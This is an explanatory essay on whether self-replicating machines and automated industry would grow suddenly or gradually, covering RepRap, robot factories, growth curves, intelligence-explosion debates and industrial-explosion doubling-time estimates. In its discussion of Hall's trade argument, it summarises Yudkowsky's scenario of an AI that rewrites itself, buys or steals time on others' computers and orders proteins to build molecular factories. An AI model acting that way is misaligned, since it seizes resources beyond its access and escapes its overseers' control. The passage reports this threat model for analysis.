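If outside suppliers provide 100 machines' worth of parts a year, the population can grow by at most 1,000 machines a year at 90% closure (c = 0.9) and 10,000 at 99% (c = 0.99). If well-supplied machines double every year, starting from one, they reach the limit after about ten and a half years at 90% closure, when there are about 1,440 of them. At 99%, they reach it after just under fourteen years, when there are about 14,400. Making the machines ten times less dependent on outside parts therefore extends exponential growth by only 3.3 years.

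The timing of an improvement can matter more than its size. Suppose the 90% machines increase by 1,000 a year until there are 10,000 of them, which takes more than eight years. At that rate, the population would need another ten years to double. If engineers then raise closure to 99%, growth jumps to about 6,900 machines a year and the doubling time drops to one year. After about six months, the outside supply limits growth again, at 10,000 machines a year. With complete closure, growth would have kept accelerating until the machines ran short of something else, such as land or energy.

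Even steady progress in closure could look abrupt near the end. If engineers added one percentage point a year, the limit would take five years to rise from 1,000 machines a year to 2,000, as closure went from 90% to 95%, but only one year to rise from 5,000 to 10,000, as closure went from 98% to 99%. But NASA's figures suggest that the last points are the most expensive, so progress would probably slow just as each point became more valuable. The model doesn't determine which effect would be larger.

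It also leaves out growth in outside industry. If R grows at 5% a year, the machines can eventually grow at 5% a year too. It leaves out wear as well. If each machine lasts ten years and outside parts allow only 1,000 new ones a year, the population levels off at 10,000. An average value of c can also mislead, because a machine that lacks one essential chip doesn't work at all. The limit comes from whichever input is scarcest relative to what each copy needs, and that input may be skilled labour.

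*It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, a proposal posted on the online forum LessWrong, shows how large the missing share can become. It describes the Autofac, an imaginary metal box a metre across that contains a small robot, a lathe, a milling machine and other tools. Its supplies would be 92% steel by weight, 6% lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2% everything else, including the electronics. The proposal estimates that the Autofac could copy itself in five weeks. This estimate takes the year a machinist might need to build another machine shop, divides it by five because the tools are a fifth of the usual size, divides it by four because the robot never rests, and doubles the result because the robot is clumsy.

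At that rate, one Autofac would become a thousand in a year and a billion in three. At first people would supply everything, but the machines would later make their own steel and electricity. People would then provide only a "starter pack" of about a kilogram for each new machine. But in the last five weeks of the plan, the population would grow from half a billion to a billion, so outside industry would have to deliver half a billion packs. If it could make only ten million a year, growth would stop being exponential after about two years, at about 1.4 million machines. Reaching a billion would then take about another century.

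The Autofac looks nearly closed because its designer measures closure by weight. Measuring it by price or difficulty of manufacture would give a lower figure, since a kilogram of cameras and chips takes much more industry to produce than a kilogram of steel.

The machines would also ask people for help when they got stuck. The essay notes that help per machine would have to fall exponentially as the number of machines grew, and proposes sharing each answer with all the machines. If a thousand people each worked 2,000 hours a year answering questions from a billion machines, each machine would get about seven seconds of help a year.

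### RepRap, a printer that people assembled

RepRap is a 3D printer that makes many of its own plastic parts. Its inventor, Adrian Bowyer of the University of Bath, began by asking why a machine on Earth should try to reproduce unaided when almost no living thing does. Machines can make objects accurately and tirelessly but are bad at some tasks that a small child finds easy. People do those tasks well but are less accurate and get tired. So Bowyer designed a machine that would print a kit of parts for its own copy and leave the assembly to people. In *RepRap*, Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011) compare these people to bees pollinating clover, and the useful things the printer makes to nectar.

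The first copy of the RepRap 3D printer began working on 29 May 2008, when it printed one of its own parts, a belt tensioner, in about 20 minutes. The parent machine had made all the copy's other printed parts, but people had bought the motors, electronics and steel rods, then assembled and adjusted the copy. Jones and colleagues report that a copy could be as accurate as its parent if someone set it up with digital callipers, which the printer couldn't make.

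RepRap made 48% of its own parts, not counting nuts, bolts and washers. Counting them, it made only 13%, since fasteners were nearly three-quarters of all the parts. Some users replaced its rolling bearings with plain ones, which raised the 48% to 57%. The RepRap website has given a figure of 70%, and said that future versions would make their own circuitry but not their own chips. A closure percentage therefore means little unless its author says what it is a percentage of. People did all the assembly, which none of these figures includes.

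There were four RepRaps at the start of 2008. Two and a half years later, Jones and colleagues estimated that there were about 4,500 derived machines. That is about ten doublings, or one every three months. Their paper also gives the volume of plastic in a RepRap and the speed of the print head, which imply that the later model could print the plastic parts of a copy in a little under 60 hours. So the population took more than thirty times as long to double as a printer took to make those parts. Most of the delay must have come from buying the other parts, assembling and adjusting the machine, using it for other things, or finding someone who wanted another one.

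A doubling time of three months is still short enough for a three-year transition, which needs just under four months on the simple assumptions used earlier. But RepRap's growth is weak evidence for a sudden transition. It started from four machines, and the world's electronics industry could easily supply a few thousand sets of motors and circuit boards, so outside parts never limited its growth. Nobody knows how many of the 4,500 machines were copies, either, because Jones and colleagues couldn't separate them from "RepStraps", printers that people made by other means in order to print RepRap parts. Companies such as MakerBot were already selling laser-cut machines of this sort, so some of the spread came from ordinary manufacturing, as a gradualist would expect.

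### Robots that assemble robots

Other engineers have automated assembly, the step that RepRap left to people, but their machines don't make their own parts. Jones and colleagues describe a robot from 2003 that could assemble a copy of itself in 135 seconds from a few ready-made subsystems. In 2005, another group built stacks of motorised cubes that could reproduce if people kept supplying more cubes.

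Copying times like these are almost no guide to how fast an industry could grow, because a machine can copy itself faster if it starts with more finished parts. NASA's team considered the extreme case of a robot that only has to insert a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete. It could reproduce in seconds, but there could only be as many robots as the factory made.

*Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms*, a paper by Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues from Neil Gershenfeld's group at MIT's Center for Bits and Atoms, describes robots that build with a supply of simple blocks. As a structure gets bigger, small robots spend more time travelling and their routes get harder to plan. The system can respond by building more robots, or larger ones. MIT News reported that the robots and the structures they build could consist of the same subunits, so one type of supply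 could be used for both.

Gershenfeld explained the attraction on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Neil Gershenfeld*) by comparing the robots to ribosomes. Ribosomes are slow, but they also make more ribosomes, so there are eventually trillions of them, enough to build an elephant. A cell makes or takes in the small molecules that its ribosomes join together, but the robots need someone to manufacture their blocks. If the supply of blocks is fixed, more robots will only use it up sooner.

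*Robotic Budding* (October 2026) is about physical self-reproduction that starts from identical cells and leads to machines of different shapes. It continues the work on modular robots, where most of the difficulty of manufacturing is in making the modules. Jones and colleagues wrote in 2011 that nobody had built a machine that could copy itself from raw materials without help, and none of this later work has produced one.

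Engineers might combine the two approaches by using a printer to make parts and a robot to assemble them. A Foresight Institute blog post describes a two-armed industrial robot called the Motoman, which took about 12 seconds to fit each major part of a machine. A RepRap has about a thousand parts, so the robot might assemble one in several hours. On these figures, printing the parts would take much longer than assembling them. But the pair would still need motors and chips, and according to the post, a Motoman would need a set of high-tech parts to build another Motoman.

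### What people do in automated factories

Factories full of robots are the closest thing to self-replicating industry at full scale. In January 1981, the Japanese company Fanuc opened a $38 million plant where robots made other robots. It planned to use 100 supervisors at first, and 200 after five years, less than a tenth of the usual number for that output. The plant ran unattended for one or two shifts out of three. But Freitas and Merkle report that it failed economically and that Fanuc eventually shut it down.

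Fanuc tried again in 1998. In the new plant, a two-armed robot assembled smaller robots, using a vision sensor and six force sensors to correct errors in position. Tilley says in *Automation, robotics, and the factory of the future* that at one Fanuc plant, only four workers per shift supervised the robots that made robots. At a Philips electric razor plant, robots outnumbered the nine production workers by more than 14 to 1.

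These figures show how little labour a robot factory can need on site, but they leave out the people who mine the metal, make the chips, generate the electricity and deliver the parts. They also leave out much of the work done before production starts. Freitas and Merkle noted in 2004 that engineers had to develop and debug most robotic assembly processes separately for each product. A factory that runs almost without workers can therefore still need many engineers whenever it changes what it makes, and a replicating factory would have to make many different things.

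In 2004, people still did most of the awkward work of routing wires, mounting optics and fitting sensors, all of which a robot factory needs to build its own robots. At an IBM keyboard factory in Texas, nobody touched the products, but a few engineers and technicians looked after the machines. At a machine tool company in Leicester, an operator set up the machines at 6 p.m. and checked them at 9 p.m., after which they ran unattended until 7 a.m.

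One commenter on the Autofac proposal had worked for a company that spent more than a decade trying to automate its production completely. Its robotic cells contained machine tools and equipment for cleaning and measuring parts. The cells commonly ran for more than six hours without human attention, though some needed it frequently. The jobs the commenter listed as still needing machinists were small, such as replacing worn cutting inserts and pulling out tangles of metal shavings. This is one person's recollection of one firm, but it fits the pattern elsewhere, with machines doing the routine work for hours and people dealing with whatever interrupted it.

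Six unattended hours are valuable to a manufacturer, because one person can look after several machines or go home for the night, but they are less valuable to a factory that has to replicate by itself. If copying the factory takes a year and production stops every six hours, people would have to step in about 1,460 times per copy. Even if robots dealt with 99% of the stoppages, a person would have to come in about once every 25 days.

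### Could general-purpose robots do the remaining jobs?

The obvious reply is that people do these jobs with two hands, two eyes and some judgement, so a sufficiently capable robot could do them too, and the commenter agreed. A robot arm with software good enough for ordinary machinists' work would reduce running costs enormously, which the commenter thought would lead to exponential growth. Manufacturers could put humanoid robots into existing factories, including the ones that make the robots, and replace the workers one job at a time, without having to design a new, fully closed factory.

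This is a serious objection to the gradualist's second premise, that people will have to build, supply and repair the first machines. Industry already makes all its own parts and tools, including chips and bearings, so the main thing it lacks is the ability to run without people. Robots that could replace workers everywhere would provide that ability, and nobody would have to shrink a chip industry to fit inside a 100-ton seed. The self-replicating system would be an entire industrial economy, and how fast it could double is a separate question. A gradualist can reply that the robots would have to be good at thousands of different jobs, including repairing one another, and that the last jobs left to people would be the hardest to automate.

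Commercial automation has been moving in this direction. *Lights-out manufacturing at full factory scale* (Easter-Robinson, 2026) describes a system from the company System 3R in which mobile robots and software connect milling, electrical machining, inspection and washing into a single workflow. The company has more than 3,000 automation installations, though that figure covers all its automation, not only factories connected in this way. The company promises nonstop production and "smarter use of skilled people", so it evidently expects its customers to keep employing some. Linking machines removes the labour of moving parts between them, but this is far short of a robot that can work out why a machine has stopped and fix it.

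The effect of replacing the remaining workers would depend on how many there were at first and how late each was replaced. Suppose that a self-replicating factory needs twelve people, four on each of three shifts, and that 12,000 qualified people are available. They could run at most 1,000 factories, however quickly the factories could otherwise multiply. If robots took over eleven of the twelve jobs, the same workforce could run 12,000 factories, which allows between three and four more doublings. If robots took over the twelfth job as well, the supply of workers would no longer limit the number of factories.

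## When does self-replication become an explosion?

If robots took over the last human jobs in a self-replicating factory, such factories could multiply for as long as they had energy, materials and room. A population of machines can follow several growth curves, and growth speeds up over time in only some of them, although people often call any growth by self-replication an explosion.

### Three growth curves

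The simplest curve is exponential growth with a fixed doubling time. After 30 doublings, one machine becomes 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. If each doubling takes a year, there are about a thousand machines after ten years, a million after twenty and a billion after thirty. Someone who first noticed the machines when there were a million of them might think they had appeared suddenly, even though their number had doubled every year from the start.

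No population can double forever, so real growth often follows a *logistic* curve, which starts out exponential and levels off at a ceiling. If K is the ceiling and k is the initial growth rate, the number of machines N grows at

dN/dt = kN(1 − N/K).

While N is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential. With a ceiling of about a billion and an initial doubling time of one year, the population after 25 years is only 3% smaller than it would be with no ceiling. It reaches half the ceiling after 30 years and 99% of it after about 37.

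*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* argues that every self-reinforcing process in the Earth's history must have reached some limit, since the planet still exists in its current form. This is good evidence that self-replication would reach a limit too, but it doesn't show that the limit is low, and growth can be sudden even with a limit. On the logistic curve, the machines go from 1% of their final number to 99% in about 13 of their initial doubling times. That takes about 13 years with the yearly doubling assumed here, but would take about 13 months if they started by doubling every month.

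Growth can also speed up, if each doubling takes less time than the one before. Let the first doubling take a time T, and let each later one take a fraction r of the time of its predecessor. All the doublings together, however many there are, take

T + rT + r²T + … = T/(1 − r), if r is less than 1.

If the first doubling takes one year and each later doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into five years. The number of machines would go to infinity, which is a mathematical singularity. The first ten doublings would take almost four and a half years, the next ten less than six months, and the ten after that 19 days. The thirtieth would take less than 14 hours. Physical limits would break the pattern before the five years were up.

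| Time taken by each doubling | To a thousand machines | To a million | To a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year every time | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |
| One year at first, longer near a ceiling of a billion | 10 years | 20 years | Never quite |
| 20% less than the one before | 4.5 years | 4.9 years | 5.0 years |
| 20% less than the one before, but at least a month | 4.5 years | 5.3 years | 6.2 years |
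| One year, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on | 2.9 years | 3.6 years | 4.0 years |

If no doubling can take less than a month, there is no singularity, but the machines still reach a billion in just over six years. Doublings that take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on don't lead to a singularity either, because the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit. Yet they produce a billion machines one year sooner than the doublings that do lead to a singularity. Ruling out a singularity therefore doesn't show that the transition would be gradual, since growth can be sudden without one.

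Extending an accelerating curve into the future is also risky. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) gives the cautionary example of human population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A famous model from 1960 implied that the population would become infinite by 2026. In 2019, the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

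### Why copying is not enough

Copying alone gives only exponential growth; a singularity also requires improvements in the machines' design. In Hall's model, the time a machine takes to copy itself depends entirely on its design, so if the design never changes, every generation takes equally long to copy itself. In Hall's "Zeno's Factory", the copying time halves at each step, and each step introduces a new design.

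Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, makes a similar distinction for minds. He calls a method of producing intelligence *extendible* if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction, the standard way of producing human-level intelligence, is not obviously extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce cleverer children.

One partial exception is that a larger population might get more out of each machine, for example by supporting more specialised ones. The doubling time would then fall without a change to any single design. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) works through a mild case in which each member's contribution rises with the logarithm of the population size. Growth then overtakes every exponential but never reaches a singularity.

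Improvement does not always lead to a singularity either. Ord distinguishes the doubling time from the *generation time*, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. If a factory always takes a year to build its successors, but better designs let it build more of them, the population might double in the first year, quadruple in the second and grow eightfold in the third. The doubling time would fall from a year to six months, then to four, and keep falling towards zero. The population would pass a billion in the eighth year, but it would still be finite on every date, because only a finite number of yearly steps would have taken place.

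For processes that advance in steps like this, Ord proves that growth reaches a singularity if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity. Gaining one unit per step is therefore enough if the steps shorten fast enough, but otherwise no gain per step is large enough.

The first nuclear reactor shows how strongly generation time can affect the speed of growth. Yudkowsky (2013) recounts in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that in December 1942 each neutron in the reactor led to an average of 1.0006 new ones. The reaction doubled every two minutes because it depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that emerge after a delay. Without that delay, the same factor of 1.0006 would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second.

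Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system might redesign the software around it in seconds, but developing a better training method takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making process could take decades. He thinks AI progress could plausibly accelerate for a while, settle into exponential growth at a much faster rate than before, and finally level off. Factories also have minimum generation times, because castings have to cool and concrete has to set.

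### What is supposed to accelerate?

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpassed people at every intellectual activity. Those activities include designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make". In Good's account, the ability to design accelerates, and there might be only one machine at each stage.

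Chalmers turned this into a chain of premises. People build an AI more intelligent than any human, it builds a significantly more intelligent successor, and so on until some system is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His crucial assumption, the *proportionality thesis*, is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each system were 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations would be enough for a hundredfold increase. But if a gain of 10% led to a gain of only 5%, then 2.5% and so on, intelligence would level off about 21% above where it began.

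Chalmers separates this from a *speed explosion*, an argument the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research. Once AI systems do the research, each doubling also makes the researchers twice as fast, so the next one takes half as long. Here T is two years and r is ½, so all the doublings together take four years. Solomonoff also considered a rapidly growing population of artificial researchers. Copying matters here because copies of an AI can work on improving the design they share.

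The inventor Ray Kurzweil relies on exponential trends in technology as a whole. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he expects AI to do everything people can do by 2029, and people to have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by 2045 by merging with AI. A billionfold increase is 30 doublings, each of which would take a little over six months if the increase ran from 2029 to 2045.

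Some trends are already faster than that. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that effective computing power is growing about tenfold a year, from better hardware (1.5 times), more investment (2.5 times) and more efficient algorithms (3 times). At that rate, a billionfold increase would take nine years. Computing power is not the same as intelligence, however, and *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds obvious weaknesses in equating the two, while agreeing with Kurzweil that people tend to underestimate exponential growth. A trend with a constant growth rate is also only exponential, so it could bring about a singularity in the sense that expectations fail, but not in the mathematical sense.

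In a 1998 model by the economist Robin Hanson, as summarised by Yudkowsky, computers can run emulations of human brains, so investors can turn capital directly into skilled labour. The model doesn't require machines that are cleverer than people. In an ordinary economy, there are eventually too few people to operate extra machines, so doubling the machines without doubling the workforce less than doubles output. If investors can buy labour too, they can double both, and output doubles. Yudkowsky reports that Hanson predicted such an economy would take between a month and a year to double.

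Hanson's account is the closest of these to self-replicating industry, because most of the growth comes from copying. It also shows that a transition could be sudden without an intelligence explosion, since a doubling time of a few months could be short enough even if it never fell further.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues that believers in a singularity have not justified the growth they assume. He is willing to grant that AI could approach human intelligence, but doubts that its intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate through several orders of magnitude. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, increases a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks that such extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and that the evidence points the other way.

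Part of that evidence is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, US regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, the figure was less than one. Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) continued between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry kept adding money and researchers while research productivity fell by a factor of 18. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not solve this, because the difficulty is in the problems themselves.

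The main reply is that AI would also increase the number of researchers. Ord sets out the model behind it. Let A be the efficiency of AI systems and L the amount of research labour. In a standard economic model, A improves at

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

Here δ is the productivity of a researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 and falls when researchers duplicate one another's work, while β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If L is fixed, growth is slower than exponential. But if AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling the systems' efficiency also doubles L. Progress is then proportional to A^(1+λ−β), and it accelerates whenever λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.7, growth explodes when β is 0.5, even though ideas get steadily harder to find, but not when β is 0.9.

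Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend this kind of model to a network of research sectors. They find that automation can offset diminishing returns because advances in one sector make research in others more productive, and because higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes only if the two effects together are strong enough.

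Thorstad's objection therefore depends on two numbers, both of which have only rough estimates. *Rebooting the singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, 2025), a reply to critics such as Thorstad, cites an estimate for software that solves linear programming problems. Growth accelerates if the value is above 1, and the estimate's 90% range, after a correction, is 0.82 to 2.42.

Copies of one AI researcher also might not contribute as much as the same number of new employees. In an online discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, a critic argued that new employees bring different ideas and training, while the copies would be identical. A co-author replied with the example of Ava, a talented engineer whom her company can duplicate. The copies would start with the same ideas, but they could retrain, whereas a company that keeps hiring has to accept less and less talented people. The critic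 agreed that a couple of extra Avas would help, but thought that a company staffed entirely by them would share all her blind spots and become a "groupthink factory". In terms of the model, they disagree about how far λ falls below 1. With lathes, by contrast, a thousand identical copies can cut a thousand times as many parts as one.

Thorstad also objects that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If nine-tenths of a task becomes almost instantaneous and the rest can't speed up, the whole task gets only about ten times faster. Better hardware needs mines, factories and power stations, and he doubts that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Hardware also faces physical limits, since the best transistors are only about ten atoms wide and packing more of them together makes circuits overheat.

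A commenter on Harris's *Summary against the singularity hypothesis* replies that inputs can often replace one another. Developers who run short of data can look for algorithms that need less, or use computing power to produce more. Such substitution is easier in software than in a factory that has run out of copper. Chalmers accepts that physics sets limits but sees little reason to think that human intelligence is close to them. A more general answer is that bottlenecks can prevent a singularity and still allow drastic change. Ord notes that if AI research ran ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, it would produce a decade of progress every year.

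Thorstad's last objection is about measurement. He cites a survey which found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess ratings, protein folding, weather prediction and similar tasks. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. Ord notes that chess ratings are logarithmic. On the usual scale, every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is also an exponential rise in the odds. The same progress can therefore look linear on one scale and exponential on another. This objection matters less for self-replicating industry, because its growth can be measured directly by counting machines or weighing steel.

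Chalmers had anticipated some of these points. He regarded diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion, but thought that small differences in design ability could have large effects. As an example, he wrote that Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person would design nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the early days of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make. Even if design ability rose in proportion to intelligence then, it might not keep doing so through many rounds of self-improvement. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing and still didn't design a computer, so intelligence and design ability are not the same.

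Thorstad seems right that one example can't support a claim about growth over many orders of magnitude. His more recent critics mostly defend a weaker claim. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson distinguish a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one they consider nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly produce dangerous changes in a short time. Genewein and colleagues agree with Thorstad that sustained growth of this kind is a strong assumption. They expect frictions to eventually level growth off into an S-curve, but say nobody knows at what point it will start to slow.

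These objections concern the intelligence of AI systems. Thorstad sets aside weaker claims about economic growth as contentious but worth serious consideration. In the discussion of Harris's summary, critics argued that standard growth models predict accelerating growth if AI can do most jobs and the economy can spend its output on more AI workers, even if ideas become much harder to find. Under more cautious assumptions, they said, growth could still be up to ten times as fast as in today's leading economies. A defender of Thorstad's paper answered that this would be a jump to a higher growth rate, not a rate that keeps rising.

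The distinction between a jump in the growth rate and an ever-rising rate is a good one, but a jump alone could matter a great deal. If an economy that grows by 2% a year began to grow by 20%, it would double every 3.8 years instead of every 35. For replicating machines, a doubling time of 3.8 years would count as gradual. A jump to Hanson's doubling time of a few months would be sudden, and Thorstad's case against ever-rising growth rates doesn't rule it out.

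### Hall's argument from trade

Hall objected to the idea that a single machine could quickly outpace everyone else. In the Foresight Institute's February 2009 essay *Singularity, part 3*, he argued that a singularity would look roughly like the second half of the computer and internet revolution, because a self-improving machine would gain more from trading with the rest of the economy than from working on itself.

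Hall estimated that roughly 30,000 people in the United States worked in fields related to cognitive science, and assumed that together they improved AI by about 60% a year, in line with Moore's law. One person's share is 0.002% a year, so a single human-level AI working only on itself would hardly improve. It would do far better to work as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware every year. As it became more capable, so would its suppliers, who could employ AI systems too. Hall concluded that a machine that tried to improve entirely by itself would fall further and further behind the market.

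Hall then tried to calculate the fastest possible growth. He imagined all 30,000 researchers giving up their jobs to 30,000 AI systems, with their salaries used to rent computers for the systems. If hardware and software each improved at the pace of Moore's law, the AI systems would be doing the work of about 5 billion people a decade later, doubling about every seven months. Hall expected the real rate to be lower, because the slowest-improving component would hold back the rest.

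This upper bound is less secure than it looks, because Hall kept the growth rate constant while the research workforce grew more than 100,000-fold. If each researcher contributed 0.002% a year, doubling the number of researchers would double the growth rate, and the workforce would become infinite in about two years. The rate would stay constant only if ideas got harder to find just quickly enough to offset the extra researchers. The falling productivity of chip research suggests some offset, but nobody has shown that it would be exact.

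Yudkowsky rejects the assumption that an AI would depend on the market for its improvements. In his most explosive scenario, the first AI to get sustained returns from self-improvement rewrites its own software and buys or steals time on other people's computers, which is quick because no one has to build a chip factory first. Before these gains run out, it becomes able to order custom proteins from laboratories by email and use them to build molecular factories. He contrasts this with a view he roughly attributes to Hanson, which is close to Hall's, that no one AI can contribute more than a tiny fraction of all progress, so growth speeds up across the whole economy and people have some chance to react.

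Hall has the stronger case for physical production, at least early on. A factory has to make and install new parts before it benefits from a better design, whereas software can revise itself in seconds. Yudkowsky's AI avoids this delay only if molecular factories are possible and the AI can design them with almost no experiments.

But while trade limits how far one machine can get ahead of the others, it doesn't limit how fast they can all advance together. If production could double every seven months, as research capacity does in Hall's calculation, replicating machines would go from producing a thousandth of all output to producing half of it in less than six years. That is much closer to sudden than to gradual.

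Like Hall's accountant, a new self-replicating factory would do better to sell whatever it made most cheaply and buy the rest from specialists, even if it could make its own bearings and chips. It could then multiply sooner than a factory that had to make everything itself, but only as fast as its suppliers could expand. The most important doubling time would be that of the whole network of factories, mines and power stations.

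## How fast could a fully automated industry double?

Estimates from 2025 and 2026 put the doubling time of a fully automated industrial economy at about a year with existing technology. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) reached this figure in *The Industrial Explosion* through rough calculations about factories and robots, then asked how much faster later doublings could be. Binder (2026) calculated it in *The AI Industrial Explosion* from US government data on what each industry buys from the others.

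In both estimates, the self-replicating system is an entire economy with robots in place of workers. Only the economy as a whole has to be closed, so neither estimate requires a universal constructor, or even a single machine that can copy itself.

The two estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting one of their two methods, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments.

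### From AI-directed workers to tiny machines

An *industrial explosion* is a feedback loop in which automated factories build more and better automated factories. In an essay written at the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar assume that AI can already do cognitive work as well as top human experts, and describe three stages that physical production might then go through.

At first, people would still do the physical work, but AI would direct it. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI system could watch and advise them in real time. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Output would double if ordinary workers became as productive as the best ones, triple if every firm were as well run as the top firms, and double again if office workers moved into manual jobs, for a combined twelvefold increase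 that they round to ten.

The tripling looks the most doubtful. Binder cites US data in which a factory at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more from its inputs than the average one. Only about a third of the spread between factories comes from things AI could plausibly replace, such as management and workers' education. The rest reflects pricing, location and measurement error. The tripling and the US figures may not measure quite the same thing, but the gap between them is large. Tenfold output would also take far more machinery and energy, unless production became much less wasteful. Binder finds that even a fully automated US economy couldn't double its energy production within two years.

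Once people couldn't work any more efficiently, robots would replace them. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, but Davidson and Hadshar estimate that a fully automated system could double in about a year.

In the last stage, very small machines would do the building, and the stock might double in days or weeks. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a later conversation between Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, calls this stage atomically precise manufacturing.

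### Two routes to a one-year doubling time

Davidson and Hadshar put more trust in the method that compares the value factories produce with the value of their buildings and equipment. In 2022, US manufacturers produced about 48 cents of value for every dollar of buildings and equipment they used. If all of that value were new buildings and equipment, they would produce another dollar's worth in about two years.

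This simple division leaves out compounding and wear. If new equipment started work at once, capital that grew by 48% a year would double in about 17 months, though wear would lengthen that time. Davidson and Hadshar make other adjustments. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which slows growth. Wages make up roughly half of manufacturers' costs, and robots would have costs of their own, but automated factories could run day and night. Better management by AI might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Overall, they estimate a doubling time of a year or less.

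Their other method is to estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months.

But the price of a robot today covers only a small share of the factory that made it. If manufacturers normally spread the cost of a factory over ten years, and the robots have to pay for a new one within a year, the part of each robot's price that covers the factory rises tenfold. Building factories in weeks would be more expensive still. These costs raise the estimated doubling time to between one and two years, and cheap AI engineering lowers it back to about one.

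Davidson and Hadshar are right to put less weight on this method. It values a robot's work at human wages, but that work would probably be worth less once robots were plentiful.

### Learning curves

If robots never became easier to make, the doubling time would stay at a year. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to fall, because manufacturers usually cut their costs as they gain experience, at a rate described by a *learning curve*. In the estimates they collected, costs halve after production has doubled 1 to 2.5 times in hardware industries, 2 to 10 times in energy industries and about 3 times in the economy as a whole. Computer chips are an extreme case, with costs halving after a fifth of a doubling.

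They assume that when robots become twice as easy to make, the stock of robots grows twice as fast. They conclude that the stock would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. If that takes d doublings, each doubling takes

r = 2^(−1/d)

times as long as the one before. The sum T/(1 − r) from the previous section then gives the time for all the doublings together. With a first doubling of one year, it comes to about two, five or eight years:

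| Doublings of the stock before growth is twice as fast | Length of each doubling relative to the last (r) | Total if the first takes 1 year | Total if it takes 3 years | Total if it takes 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 years | 6 years | 10 years |
| 3 | 0.79 | 5 years | 15 years | 24 years |
| 5 | 0.87 | 8 years | 23 years | 39 years |
| 10 | 0.93 | 15 years | 45 years | 75 years |

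The total is proportional to the first doubling time, so an error there affects everything that follows. The essay's main text puts the first doubling at about a year, but an appendix concludes that it would take "a few years". Five years is also a serious possibility. In an online reply, Davidson pointed out that the analysis assumes people reinvest all output, whereas today they reinvest about 20% and consume the rest. If that continued, each doubling would take five times as long.

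On the simple assumptions used earlier, replicating machines need ten doublings to go from a thousandth of all output to half. If the first doubling takes a year, all ten take about 2, 4.4 or 5.8 years for d = 1, 3 or 5. If the first takes five years, all ten take about 10, 22 or 29. The transition can therefore be sudden or nearly gradual with the same learning curves, depending on how much people choose to consume.

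A stock of robots could not keep doubling forever. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could run about 10¹⁴ humanoid robots, a billion times as many as people have made so far. A billionfold increase would cut the doubling time to a few days under their slowest learning curve and to less than a second under their fastest, which suggests that the fastest curve should not be extended that far.

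Some of the online discussion was about whether learning curves would hold. One commenter thought that highly intelligent AI systems would learn more from each robot they built, so costs would fall more steeply. Davidson expected a one-time gain instead. If AI learned ten times as much per robot, growth might reach a given speed with 10 billion robots instead of 100 billion, but would then follow the same curve. The commenter also gave firewood as an example of a curve that went flat, since its price probably stayed much the same for hundreds of thousands of years, however much people cut, until machines took over the logging. Davidson guessed that experience stops helping near the limits of a technology, and that only research can then start a new curve.

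### Doubling in days

Davidson and Hadshar used biology to estimate the fastest speed an industrial explosion might reach. Some bacteria can double in hours, but such simple organisms may be unable to build complex machines, so the pair looked at animals with brains, which can respond to what they sense. In good conditions, a population of fruit flies can double in days and a population of rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore suggested days or weeks as the shortest time in which robots could double in number.

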